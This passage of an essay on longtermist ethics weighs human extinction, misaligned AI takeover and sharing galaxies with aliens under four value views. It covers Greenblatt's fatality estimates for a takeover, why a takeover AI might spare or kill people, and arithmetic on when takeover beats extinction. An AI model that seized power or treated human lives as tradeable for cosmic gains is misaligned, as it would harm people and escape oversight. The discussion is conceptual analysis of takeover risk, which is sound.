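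The comparison does matter for precautions for cases where alignment has failed. If a misaligned AI would do worse than the aliens it displaced, it would be better if the AI stayed on Earth. Riché suggests giving early AI systems an aversion to settling space, which developers could remove once they were able to correct the systems' goals. But developers who failed to give an AI the values they intended might also fail to give it this aversion.

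### Takeover that leaves people alive

Takeover and extinction also differ in how many people die. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt guesses that a misaligned takeover would kill about half of the people then alive, on average, and has about a 25% chance of killing everyone. The AI might kill people to make seizing power easier, or its industry might boil the oceans. But keeping humans alive would probably delay its expansion by less than a month and lose it well under a billionth of its eventual resources. The AI might therefore spare them if it cared about them even slightly, or if someone else who cared about them compensated it. A commenter put the chance that the AI would have even that much reason to spare us at no more than 10% to 15%.

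Whether a few billion humans survived on one planet would make almost no difference to an impartial judge interested in distant galaxies. It could decide between takeover and extinction on the fixed-bonus view, which gives humanity's survival a value *B* of its own. If humanity has a 75% chance of surviving takeover, takeover is worth 0.11 + 0.75 × *B*, against 0.28 for extinction at *s* = 0.84. Takeover is then better if *B* is more than about 0.23, or nearly a quarter of the value of everything humans could do with all their galaxies. A bonus worth 1,000 galaxies out of a billion would be far too small to make takeover better.

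The calculation also assumes that any kind of survival gets the full bonus. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical superintelligent AI that conserves *Homo sapiens* as we have conserved giant pandas, and classifies this outcome as an existential catastrophe.

The views also disagree about what should count as extinction. For the debate, Tremlett defined "our" extinction as the end of intelligent life that originated on Earth, so a world in which happy, conscious AI systems had killed every human would not count. That definition suits someone who takes the impartial view, and perhaps Hanson, who regards AI systems as descendants. Williams would surely have thought it left out what matters most, the survival of humans.

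### Dividing the galaxies

If humanity survives and meets aliens, someone will have to decide how to divide the universe between them. Soares suspects that meeting aliens would improve the future. He expects the nearest ones to be more than 100 million light-years away, so each side would probably hold many galaxies before they met. He also thinks people may find, on reflection, that they care a great deal about aliens getting a fair share of the universe.

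But he doesn't think we should be indifferent about who gets a particular galaxy. If our region turned out to be three times as rich as theirs, he would not give them a third of our stars to make the shares equal. Fairness matters to him, but in most cases not enough to justify the loss. (He makes an exception for a gift that repays a bargain with civilizations in other possible worlds.)

The size of the loss depends on *r*. Suppose humans hold three units of territory and aliens one, with *r* = 0.4. The total value is 3 + 0.4 = 3.4. If humans give the aliens one unit, so that each side holds two, the total falls to 2 + 0.8 = 2.8, a loss of 0.6, or about 18%. At *r* = 1 the gift leaves the total unchanged, so even the smallest concern for fairness is enough to justify it.

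The impartial view by itself favours giving resources to whoever would produce the most welfare, rather than sharing them equally. If *r* = 2, aliens should get everything beyond what existing humans need, and if *r* = 0.5, humans should ideally have the aliens' galaxies too. An impartial person who finds this repellent needs a further principle, such as respect for what others already hold.

Diminishing returns would also support sharing. If the value of each civilization grew only with the square root of its territory, the best division would give aliens *r*² units of territory for every unit that humans had. Aliens would get half at *r* = 1 and a fifth at *r* = 0.5. Returns could diminish in this way if a civilization's first galaxies contained most of its variety and later ones mostly repeated it. Total hedonists would not have this reason to share, because they think the billionth happy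 galaxy adds as much value as the first.

It is also unclear what an equal share would be. Giving each civilization the same amount would give a species of a thousand individuals as much as a species of a trillion, while dividing by population would reward whichever side breeds or copies itself faster before the count. Both sides might find it easier to accept whatever boundary their expansion had produced and trade across it, which is roughly what Soares expects.

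The multiplier form of the view that favours humanity implies that humans should claim as much empty space as they can, while the fixed-bonus form implies that they need only a secure home and can be generous with the rest. If McMahan is right about the limits of partiality, neither form gives humans much reason to take galaxies from aliens who already live there.

Respect for others' property might extend even to owners who waste it, such as the law-abiding paperclip sect that Carlsmith imagines. The question is harder when an owner threatens a third party. Soares imagines hostile aliens about to exterminate a gentler species that lives inside their territory. He would not go to war to stop them, but he would pay for the gentler species' safety.

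People who haven't decided which of these principles is right have a reason to postpone the division. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests a temporary ban on claiming or settling resources beyond Earth, to prevent a premature and irreversible allocation. If Greenblatt is right about the effects of delay, waiting even a year would lose well under a billionth of the total. The main risk is that somebody ignores the ban.

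### Recommendations of the four views

| View | Human extinction | Misaligned AI takeover | Sharing space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | The long-run loss is small if good aliens would take over, so improving the future may come first | Compare the welfare the AI would create with *s* × *r* | Favour whoever would use resources best, within any limits set by rights |
| Special weight for humanity | Prevent it, whatever aliens would do | Prevent it; survival under the AI may be better than extinction | Secure a human home; claim more only on the multiplier form |
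| Descendants and chosen successors | Prevent it unless accepted successors carry on | Reject an AI that seized power, unless origin alone makes it a descendant | Count digital descendants' territory as ours |
| One's own reflective values | Nearly everything is lost if aliens' values are far from ours | Probably worse than leaving space to aliens, if the AI's values are further away still | Welcome and trade with aliens, but don't give galaxies away |

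Killing living people matters on all four views. An impartial judge counts each victim's lost happiness and frustrated wishes in full. Someone loyal to humanity has more reason to protect living humans than anyone else. People who favour descendants want a willing handover, and few people would expect to endorse mass killing after reflection. Riché says the ordinary reasons for preventing nuclear war and pandemics remain even if *s* and *r* are both close to 1.

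A purely maximizing impartial view counts the deaths but could still hold that a big enough gain in distant galaxies outweighs all eight billion of them, and Baum accepts something close to this. Ruling out such a trade in principle requires adding a right not to be killed for the general good, which any of the four views can include. Even without such a right, the calculation is too uncertain to justify killing anyone, because Riché's recovered share depends on a disputed theory of how to make decisions, and nobody has observed any aliens from which to estimate *r*.
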